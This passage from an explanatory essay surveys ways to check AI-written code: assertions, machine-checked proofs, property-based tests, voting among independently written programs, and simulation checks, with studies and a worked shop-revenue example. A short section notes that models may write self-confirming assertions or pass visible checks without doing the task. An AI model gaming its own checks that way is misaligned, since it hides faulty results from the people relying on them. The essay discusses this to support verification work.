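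The 110 programs averaged 23 lines, so these results may not carry over to larger ones. Prasetya and colleagues found a similar benefit from testing when they gave 24 models only descriptions of 40 new tasks. No model got every task right, and automatically generated tests exposed wrong conditions that the hand-written tests had accepted.

### When one model writes the code and the checks

An assertion is useful only if it can disagree with the code. Suppose the model that wrote the faulty revenue program adds this line, where `net` is its answer:

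```python
assert net == joined["amount"].sum() - joined["refund"].sum()
```

The line repeats the faulty calculation on the same faulty table, so it compares 250 with 250 and passes without checking the answer. The earlier assertions work because they use the original order and refund files.

Misreadings are harder to catch. If the model thinks net revenue includes tax, it will probably include it in both the code and the contract. A contract derived from existing code has the same weakness because, as Prasetya and colleagues point out, it may inherit the code's bugs.

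Four of the Dafny contracts differed from the experts', and all four fitted the code better than they fitted the written request. One request was for any position where a value occurs in a list. The program searched from the beginning, so it always found the first position, and the model's contract required the first position even though the request allowed any. The code met this contract and passed the ordinary tests, but replacing it later with an equally good search from the end would break the contract.

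To detect contracts that guarantee too much, Faria and colleagues added tests that should fail. For example, the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3 of the list [3, 2, 1, 3], so a test that requires position 0 should fail. If Dafny proves that the test passes, the contract wrongly rules out position 3. They sent the tests that unexpectedly passed back to Claude Opus 4.5, which corrected all four contracts.

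The shop owner can do something similar without knowing how to program. They can add a second refund for an order to a copy of the refund file, or delete an order that has a refund, and run the program again. The program should either change its answer by the right amount or stop. If it gives a wrong figure without stopping, an assertion is missing.

Someone other than the code's author can also write the checks. In the part of VERINA where a model writes the code, specification and proof, Ye and colleagues count the proof only if it shows that the code meets the human-written specification. A model therefore can't pass by writing a specification that just restates its code. In a system that Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, one agent writes each statement and another tries to prove or disprove it without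 changing it. Two agents running on the same model may still misread the request in the same way, and only the person who made the request can rule that out.

Models may pass a check they can see without doing the task, so people should hide some checks and store the rest where models cannot edit them.

### Machine-checked proof

An assertion tests only the inputs the program receives. If no order in the file has two refunds, the row-count assertion passes and the faulty join goes unnoticed until next month. A machine-checked proof covers every input the precondition allows. The argument about `find_max` and its invariant is a small proof of this kind, which Lean can check step by step.

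A reader who trusts the proof checker doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, or even understand the proof. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that a model's mistakes in a proof do no harm because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The reader still has to understand the statement that the proof establishes, which may be only a few lines even when the proof is very long.

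Models have quickly become good at proving whether programs meet their specifications. In the original VERINA tests, o3 produced a valid proof for 4.9% of the tasks with one attempt at each. Ganguly and colleagues' system, which runs many copies of Claude Fable 5, proved for all 189 tasks either that the program meets its specification or that it does not. On the VeriContest benchmark, agents proved every theorem in a median of three minutes and for about a dollar each, according to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026).

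Larger software remains harder to verify. *Vero* (2026) has 43 tasks that require agents to write collections of linked files and prove them correct. The best agent completed 27 tasks and met more than 80% of the individual specifications, but it had trouble organising the proofs and keeping the files consistent.

The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with generated inputs to find crashes. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

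The statements cover 239 of the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses to pass data to the libraries. To satisfy them, each test program must end normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the inputs must be smaller than 64 MB, and the proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The proofs cover every input within those limits. But a library that reads an image and returns the wrong colours without crashing could still satisfy the same statement.

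A statement about the right answer would be more useful, but it is easier to get wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming tasks with human-written specifications in Lean. The agents found arguable errors in 80 of the specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. A valid proof against one of those 80 would certify that a program does something other than what its description specifies. Another 13 tasks had descriptions with more than one reasonable reading.

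Proofs also depend on software that they don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by a programmer who writes as kirancodes, describes tests of a file-compression program that AI agents had written and partly verified in Lean. One of its main theorems says that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original, though this alone doesn't guarantee that the program makes the data smaller. An AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it did find two bugs. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had tried to prove correct. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and a damaged 156-byte file could trigger it.

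## Property-based tests

A property-based test generates inputs, runs the program on each one and checks a general rule about the output, so nobody has to know the right answer for any particular input. An assertion, by contrast, runs only on whatever inputs the program receives.

### The rule, the generator and the oracle

Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the claim behind such a test as

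for every input x: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))

Here f is the program, pre is its precondition and P is the property. There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so the test tries a sample. It needs a generator to produce valid inputs and an oracle to check the property on each input and its output.

The method became known through QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell (Claessen and Hughes, 2000). One of the paper's examples is a function that reverses a list. Reversing a one-item list must leave it unchanged. Reversing two joined lists must give the same result as reversing each and joining the results in the opposite order. Only the correct function satisfies both rules.

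QuickCheck tries each rule on 100 random inputs. Claessen and Hughes also wrote an incorrect version of the second rule, which left the two lists in their original order. QuickCheck reported a failure for [2] and [−2, 1], because reversing the combined list gives [1, −2, 2], while the faulty rule requires [2, 1, −2]. The error was in the rule, but a failing test doesn't show whether the rule or the program is wrong.

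A passing test can also mislead if the generator is poor. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list, and had QuickCheck discard random lists that weren't in order. Short lists are more likely to be in order by chance. In one run of 100 tests, 49 lists were empty and 32 had a single item, so only 19 tests tried a longer list. They fixed this with a generator that produces only ordered lists.

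### Finding a failure and shrinking it

Hypothesis, a Python library, tries 100 inputs by default. If a fault affects one input in 20, 100 independent random inputs will expose it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99%. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is about 10%. Hypothesis improves on these odds by favouring awkward inputs, such as extreme values.

Hatfield-Dodds (2020), in *Falsify your Software*, gives an example with softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities:

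softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (sum of e^(xⱼ) over the whole list)

The outputs of the softmax function must add up to 1. A program that followed the formula directly passed an ordinary test on the numbers 0 to 4. A property-based test of the sum failed almost at once, and Hypothesis reported the input [710.0]. Standard 64-bit floating point can't hold e^710, so the program divided infinity by infinity. Subtracting the largest number from every entry before taking exponentials solves the problem.

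The input that first exposes a fault may be a long list of strange numbers. Hypothesis then shrinks it by looking for a simpler input that still fails. To do this, it simplifies the sequence of random choices that produced the input and generates a new input from the result (MacIver and Donaldson, 2020, *Test-case reduction via test-case generation*). A person who could not have written the program may still be able to work out the right answer for a list with one or two entries.

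Running more inputs has limited benefit. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, planted faults in programs and found that 76% of the faults the tests caught appeared within the first 20 inputs. If a rule can't detect a fault, more inputs won't reveal it.

### Kinds of rule

A rule may set bounds on the output. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, and a temperature can't fall below −273.15 °C. Such rules are easy to write, but many wrong answers satisfy them.

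A round-trip rule requires that an operation followed by its inverse return the original value. Hatfield-Dodds recommends that any project's first property-based test save and reload data. Round-trip tests in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, found that converting a time to another format and back could shift it by up to 20 microseconds over several centuries. That error is far too large for studies that time pulsars over decades.

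A test can also compare the program with a simpler or independent one. NumPy, Python's main numerical library, has a function that should give the same result with or without a speed optimisation. A programmer who added an optimisation wrote code that checked whether an array contained the number 1 instead of whether any of its dimensions was 1. The existing test used arrays full of ones and kept passing. Testing arrays with varied contents and shapes exposes the fault.

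When nobody knows the right answer, a test can check a rule that relates the outputs for two inputs. Programmers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu, and gives the example that squaring a number and squaring its negative must produce the same result. Invariance rules, such as the one about reversing the rows of the shop's order file, are a common type.

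Even experts can get these relations wrong. Adding the same number to every input of softmax leaves the output unchanged. Hatfield-Dodds incorrectly suggests that multiplying every input by the same number does too. Doubling the inputs 0 and 1 changes the outputs from 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.12 and 0.88. A test of the multiplication rule would report a bug in a correct program.

### Testing a weighted mean

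Suppose the shop sold three items at £10 and one at £20, and the owner wants the average price per item sold. The right answer is (3 × 10 + 1 × 20) / 4 = £12.50. An AI system writes a program that ignores the quantities and returns £15. These three rules are all true of a weighted mean:

- the result lies between the lowest and highest price;
- reordering the rows changes nothing;
- doubling every price doubles the result.

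The faulty program satisfies all of them on every input, because they are equally true of an ordinary mean. None of them involves the weights. A rule that does is that a weight of 3 must have the same effect as three copies of the row:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

def weighted_mean(values, weights):
    return sum(values) / len(values)      # faulty: ignores the weights

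rows = st.lists(st.tuples(st.integers(0, 100), st.integers(1, 5)), min_size=1)

@given(rows)
def test_copies(rows):
    values = [v for v, w in rows]
    weights = [w for v, w in rows]
    copies = [v for v, w in rows for _ in range(w)]
    ones = [1] * len(copies)
    assert abs(weighted_mean(values, weights) - weighted_mean(copies, ones)) < 1e-6
```

The generator, `rows`, produces lists of prices from 0 to 100 with quantities from 1 to 5. The last line is the oracle. For the owner's data, the program returns 15 from the two original rows and 12.5 from the four copies, so the test fails. The test checks only that the two results match, so its writer doesn't need to know that 12.5 is right.

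The four rules still accept some wrong programs. A program that returned the median price, counting each copy, would give £10 for this data and satisfy all four. A comparison with a simpler program rules this out by requiring the result to equal the sum of the prices divided by their number when every weight is 1. Together with the copies rule, this requirement allows only one answer for whole-number weights, because the copies rule turns any such problem into one where every weight is 1.

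Researchers plant faults in programs to measure how complete contracts are, and this is also a good way to find gaps like these. The owner can ask for a version of the program that ignores the weights and see whether any test fails.

Like assertions, rules need a small tolerance for rounding. In Python, the mean of three prices of 0.1 comes out slightly above 0.1, which would break the first rule.

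### Agents that write the tests

Thinking of good rules is the hard part for most programmers, and AI agents can now do much of it. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 look for bugs in 100 Python packages. For each part of a package, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed rules that the code was meant to satisfy, and tested them with Hypothesis. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the program or the test was at fault, then either reported a bug or revised the test.

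One rule was that samples from the Wald distribution, which takes only positive values, should never be negative. NumPy's function sometimes returned negative samples. The agent found the bug but proposed the wrong fix. The researchers traced the error to an unstable calculation and rewrote it, and NumPy accepted their version.

In another case, the agent tested the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday and found a date function that broke it for some years in the Julian calendar. The maintainers replied that the function behaved as intended, because of the difference between calendars. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues write in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that only the maintainers can settle such a case.

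Bug reports from real software can't show how many bugs an agent missed. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this with *PBT-Bench*, a benchmark of 100 problems with 365 bugs planted in 40 Python libraries. Random inputs almost never trigger these bugs, so an agent has to work out from the documentation which inputs to generate. A test counts as finding a bug only if it fails on the faulty library and passes after the researchers remove that bug.

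The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs on average, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. Different models and prompts found different bugs. If a bug counts as found when at least two of three runs expose it, the best combination of model and prompt found 86.8%, and all 16 combinations together found 99.5%. Much of that improvement came from running Sonnet 4.6 with both prompts.

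Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the bugs when told only to write a test that fails, because it usually stopped after the first one. When told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification, it found 80.8%. It therefore helps to ask for a test of every documented rule.

With the fuller prompt, 62% of the sampled failures were problems with the generator. Half of those tests discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and the others drew values from the wrong range. Claessen and Hughes found the same weakness in their tests of ordered lists.

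### Ten programs in five fields

Naziri and colleagues ran Maaz and colleagues' agent with Claude Opus 5 on five kinds of program: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and software that serves language models. Many of these programs take input in their own language, such as database queries, so the agent had to generate valid text in those languages.

The researchers filed 180 bug reports. Maintainers confirmed 109 of them, of which 65 were new bugs and 44 had also been reported by other people. They have fixed 23 of the new bugs and rejected three reports, and 68 reports await an answer. Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes, hangs or similar visible failures, and the rest were wrong results.

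For example, replacing text in an empty string in the ArangoDB database should return an empty string, but it returned a missing value. A tool in the job scheduler cronie wrongly listed an extra run at midnight on Monday for a job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday.

The program's documentation stated the rule behind 78% of the tests. An AI-written analysis for the shop has no documentation, so the rules for testing it have to come from mathematics or from the owner's request, which the model may misread.

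Some documented behaviour is also hard to observe. The manual for cronie explains which lines of a file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't report how it has read a line. To find out, the agent wrote 1,000 settings, the maximum allowed, and then added the line in question. An error message meant that cronie had read the line as a setting.

### How many reported bugs are false alarms

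The share of false alarms depends on how much checking comes before the report:

| What people judged | Number judged | Genuine bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the finished tests (Naziri and colleagues) | 30 | 30% |
| Bug reports written by the agent (Maaz and colleagues) | 50 | 56% |
| The agent's highest-ranked reports (Maaz and colleagues) | 21 | 86% |
| Reports that researchers had read and reproduced, and maintainers had answered (Naziri and colleagues) | 112 | 97% |

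The studies used different models and programs, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The samples are also small, so the true figure for the first row could be anywhere from 17% to 48%. Still, when an AI-written test fails, the test itself may be wrong.

Deciding which failures are genuine takes expertise. The two people who judged the 50 reports initially agreed only weakly (0.31 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). For later reports, Maaz and colleagues paid three experts, who spent an average of an hour on each bug. Finding candidate bugs is cheap by comparison, at $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug.

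### Scientific code that suits such rules

Property-based tests work best where theory constrains the output. Conversions between units, coordinates or file formats can be tested by converting back. Statistical functions have bounds and symmetries, and simulations often have quantities that must stay constant. A check on the plausible size of a result would have caught the astrophysics programs that were wrong by a factor of about 100,000. Hatfield-Dodds also cites work in bioinformatics, where metamorphic relations exposed a mistake in a program's specification as well as errors in code.

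Optimisation, which means finding the best plan within given limits, suits these rules especially well. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) derive from theory how the best result must respond when the data change. Raising a budget, for instance, can never make the best plan worse. Their tests flagged none of 326 correct models. An earlier method, which flagged a model if its result stayed the same after a drastic change to a limit, wrongly flagged 54.9% of the same models, because a limit with room to spare has no effect on the best plan.

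The tests caught 56.1% of the main kinds of planted error. Some errors are hard to find by changing one number at a time. Suppose the shop must send 120 parcels, vans carry 40 for £60 a trip, and bikes carry 10 for £20. If part-trips are allowed, the cheapest plan uses three van trips and costs £180. A program that mistakenly multiplies the bikes' capacity by ten gives £24. Doubling the number of parcels doubles this cost, as it should, so that check misses the error.

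Swapping all the figures for vans and bikes exposes the error. The correct cost stays at £180 because only the names have changed, but the faulty program's answer falls from £24 to £18. No test of this kind can detect a program that multiplies every cost by the same factor. Such a program would still choose the best plan but show the owner the wrong price.

The tests avoid false alarms only when the meaning of each number in the problem is known. When a language model had to work this out from the text, the tests flagged 155 models that had given the right answer. Only 23.2% of those flags revealed a real structural defect in the flagged model, and most of the others arose because the language model misread the role of a number.

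## Independent reimplementation and voting between programs

A program can satisfy every rule its tester thought of and still print a wrong number. If someone else writes a second program from the same request, anyone can compare the two outputs without a rule or a known answer. The idea is older than software. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) write in *Modelling software design diversity* that Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend using two human computers for one calculation.

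In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification, every program runs on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them give. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978. Coding three programs costs about three times as much as coding one, so the method spread mainly in aviation and railways. Airbus used separately written programs in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against them for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. AI models have removed most of the cost of writing extra programs, but whether those programs are worth having depends on how often they fail on the same inputs.

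### What a vote promises

Suppose three programs each fail on 1% of inputs, and their failures are independent. The majority is wrong if at least two of them fail on the same input:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%, more than thirty times better than a single program.

Now suppose that half of each program's failures occur on inputs where all three fail. The majority is wrong on all of those inputs, which are 0.5% of the total, and the unshared failures add less than 0.01 percentage points to its failure rate. Voting therefore only halves the failure rate, and adding ten more programs with the same shared failures would not bring it below 0.5%.

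### Why separate programs fail together

Two programs can fail together even if their authors never met, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the effect for NASA. Let d(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the programs people might write from the specification that would get x wrong. A randomly chosen program then fails on a random input with probability

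P(one fails) = average of d(x)

If two people write programs separately, both programs fail on a particular input x with probability d(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of d(x)² = (average of d(x))² + variance of d(x)

The last step follows because variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. If failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

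The shop's revenue program shows how large the second term can be. Suppose 5% of monthly files contain an order with two refunds, 40% of programs join the tables wrongly, and nothing else goes wrong. One program fails on 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% of files. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.04% of files, but they both fail on 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.8%, twenty times as often. A vote among three programs fails on 1.76% of files, only slightly less than the 2% for one program.

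If 60% of programs joined the tables wrongly, voting would raise the failure rate from 3% of files for one program to 3.24% for a majority of three. Eckhardt and Lee show that voting helps on average as long as no input makes more than half of the programs fail. When more than half do fail on an input, each added pair of programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

Even rare shared failures can greatly increase the number of programs a vote needs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical but plausible case in which a program fails on 0.02% of inputs on average and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Getting the vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but takes seventeen under Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which accounts for shared failures.

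### The 1986 experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program in Pascal without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

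The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of inputs. To find out how many joint failures to expect, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

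Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle at one of them can be 180° as well as 0°. Knight and Leveson blame neither mistake on the specification, which had already been used and corrected in an earlier experiment. Programs from different universities also shared faults, and the program by the student with the most experience of similar systems had several faults in common with others.

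Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper concludes only that independence failed for this one problem and that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. It does not conclude that voting is useless.

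On the same data, voting reduced the failure rate about nineteenfold. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that a single program failed on about 698 inputs in a million on average, and a vote among three on about 37. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

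The benefit of voting is hard to predict. In a second experiment that Littlewood and colleagues analysed, with 20 programs and about 900,000 tests each, the improvement ranged from twofold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the testers simulated. The improvement was smallest in the condition where the individual programs were most reliable.

### The same task given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. They used the original specification and asked each of 23 models, run through five agent systems, for a program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21, twelve produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed and four produced one that gave wrong answers.

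On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent system did not prevent shared failures, and many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the joint failures came from the same geometric mistake. Two of the conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so a program has to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many of the agents' programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same for a triangle with no angle above 90°, but they can be very different for a flat triangle. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. The faulty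 programs would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

The published counts fit the simple explanation that 18 of the 48 programs share this mistake and fail on the same 419 inputs. A program with that failure rate has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance tests were unlikely to catch it.

### What the vote gained

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and had each group vote. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

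The flawless groups are weaker evidence than they seem. A group with two flawless programs can't lose a vote, whatever the third program does. The number of groups with at least two of the 27 flawless programs is

(27 × 26 / 2) × 21 + (27 × 26 × 25 / 6) = 7,371 + 2,925 = 10,296

Of the groups that never failed, 87% had a majority of programs that never failed individually. Of the 7,000 groups without such a majority, where voting had to correct errors, 1,548 never failed.

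Voting did little to correct the shared mistake. A group of three gets the 419 inputs wrong if it contains at least two of the 18 faulty programs. There are 5,406 such groups, and only 46 other groups ever failed. On the 419 inputs, a program picked at random is wrong 37.5% of the time and a group of three 31% of the time, close to what Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts for an input of that difficulty. Voting removed nearly all the unshared failures, but most of those came from a single program that failed 10,469 times.

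| Failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures of one program | 698 | 387 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures of a vote among three | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, but a vote among the agents' programs was worse than a vote among the students'. The students made many different mistakes, which a majority can outvote, while the agents mostly made the same mistake. The comparison is rough because the agents got no second chance after failing the acceptance tests. The Shape of Code adds that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment, so its students may be a weak benchmark.

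Choosing OpenAI's Codex would have worked better than voting, because all 11 of its accepted programs were flawless. But someone would have had to test the programs to know that.

### Voting on 224 problems

Results from one specification can't show how common shared mistakes are. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three prompt styles. They left out problems that nearly every program solved or failed, and discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed three basic tests.

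They measure the benefit of voting with a quantity they call redundancy effectiveness:

effectiveness = (share right after voting − average share right) / (share right if failures were independent − average share right)

For example, if single programs solve 88% of problems, a vote solves 91%, and a vote among independent programs would solve 95%, the effectiveness is (91 − 88)/(95 − 88) = 3/7, or about 0.43. A value of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would have if the programs were independent.

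| How the researchers formed the groups | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| At least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| At least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The share of problems solved rose only from 88% to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. Changing the model helped most and rewording the prompt hardly helped, so asking three models is better than asking one model the same question three times. No pair of models beat the best single model. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS together reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

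Probably no set of programs can reach an effectiveness of 1, because the calculation treats all tests of a problem as equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, even programs by authors with nothing in common would score below 1 if some tests were harder than others. The low scores therefore don't show how much of the overlap comes from similar training. The gap between groups of programs from one model and groups from several models is better evidence that models repeat their own mistakes.

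Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem about how values connect on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. On another problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and 209 of them came from four models.

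### Shared errors across models

The same overlap appears outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. It reports substantially more agreement between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually accurate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made predictions on 568 questions. Their errors had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters.

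Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite pattern for accuracy, with stronger models having more distinct failures than weaker ones. The two results may be compatible, because strong models avoid the simple programming mistakes that weak ones share but may still give the same plausible wrong answer to a hard question. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so it remains unclear whether the errors left in the best programs will be more or less alike.

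### Choosing among many programs from one request

Voting can also be used to choose one program instead of running three permanently. A system can have a model write dozens of programs for one question and pick one by comparing what they do. *Semantic Voting* (2026) describes a method that runs every program on the same inputs and records each result or type of error. It groups programs with identical records and returns the shortest program from the largest group, preferring groups that ran without errors.

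Suppose ten programs for the shop's net revenue print 150 four times, 250 three times, and 180, 130 and 0 once each. The system returns a program that prints 150, the right answer, although six of the ten programs are wrong. The method relies on the assumption that "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse", as *UCoder* (2025) puts it. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) similarly assumes that several models will reproduce the right behaviour more consistently than any particular wrong one.

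Grouping programs only when all their outputs match can waste information. Suppose program A is right on all three inputs, B is wrong on the first, C is wrong on the second, and D and E give the same wrong answers throughout. D and E form the largest group. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) instead scores each program by how often its individual outputs agree with those of the others. A agrees with another program in 4 of its 12 comparisons, and each of the others in only 3, so A wins. In the paper's tests, this scoring consistently beat an earlier voting method.

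No way of counting votes helps if the most common answer is wrong. If five of the ten revenue programs made the faulty join, the system would choose 250. The circumcircle mistake shows that wrong programs can be very uniform, and a vote would have favoured it if 25 of the 48 agents had made it. Analysts can also reach different answers without making an error, and then the largest group only shows which choice is most popular. If no test file contains an order with two refunds, a program with the faulty join gives the same results as a sound program and ends up in the same group.

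### What disagreement reveals

A system with two programs can detect a disagreement between them but can't settle it by majority vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned signals red when its two programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, the computers controlling the wing flaps disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart.

Flagging disagreements between programs handles shared mistakes better than taking a majority vote. Suppose someone picks two of the 48 interceptor programs at random and compares them on the 419 troublesome inputs. Since 18 of the 48 are faulty, at least one of the pair has the circumcircle mistake in 61% of cases. In 78% of those cases the other program is sound, so the outputs differ and reveal the fault. This comparison doesn't require knowing the right answer beforehand, and it identifies an input to examine. If the input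 is three points in a flat triangle, a person can work out the right answer with a drawing. TiCoder similarly asks users about inputs on which candidate programs differ.

Agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both can make the same error. Suppose each program is wrong 10% of the time, and half of each program's errors are shared and produce the same wrong answer. The programs then agree about 90% of the time, and an agreed answer is right about 94% of the time, versus 90% for one program alone. If their wrong answers never matched, an agreed answer would always be right. The most likely shared error is a misread question, particularly when one model writes both programs. The same is true when one model writes both the code and its assertions.

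Some disagreements are harmless. Rounding can make two correct programs differ slightly, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. Other disagreements come from gaps in the specification. Two of the interceptor conditions don't specify whether to compare an angle itself or the angle that completes the full circle. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to this choice, which matters in borderline cases. Programs can also disagree because they are based on different scientific assumptions. *How Reliable is Scientific Software* (Wilson, 2021) describes a comparison of five programs that process sonar echoes from the sea floor, where some differences came from such assumptions and others from the calculations.

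The most thorough comparison of this kind used seismic software, which oil companies rely on to decide where to drill. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) describes how Hatton and a colleague gave nine commercial packages the same data and settings. Competing companies had developed the packages separately, but much of each one implemented the same published mathematics. Each processing step used the output of the step before it, and Hatton compared the packages after every step.

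After the first step, which only read the data from tape, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, apart from two small errors that the comparison exposed. By the time a geologist would inspect the result, agreement had fallen from six significant figures to one. When one package ran on different computers, its results agreed to four figures. Geologists confirmed that the differences between packages could change their conclusions, and Hatton notes that a company could drill a $20 million well in the wrong place. According to the abstract of the 1994 paper on the experiment, which Wilson reprints, the disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

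The errors weren't random, and different packages strayed furthest at different steps, so we can't just trust the majority or drop the worst package. The disagreements were still useful, because several times Hatton reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, and each time they found a fault and removed the discrepancy by fixing it.

The shop owner can also compare programs step by step. The owner could ask models from two different developers to write the program, without showing either the other's work, and have both programs print gross sales, total refunds and net revenue. If one program makes the faulty join, the refunds match at 30, but gross sales are 280 in one and 180 in the other. Adding up three orders by hand then shows which program to correct.

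## Verifying AI-written simulations

Hatton could measure how much the results of nine seismic packages differed, but not how far each was from the correct answer, because nobody knew it. For part of the work, testers of a simulation can avoid this problem by choosing a solution first and then giving the program a problem that has that solution.

A simulation predicts how a system behaves by solving equations that describe it. These equations typically state how a quantity such as temperature or pressure changes over space and time. Few of them have a solution that can be written as a formula, so the program divides space and time into small steps and approximates the equations with arithmetic on the values at each step. In a correct program, the result becomes more accurate as the steps get smaller.

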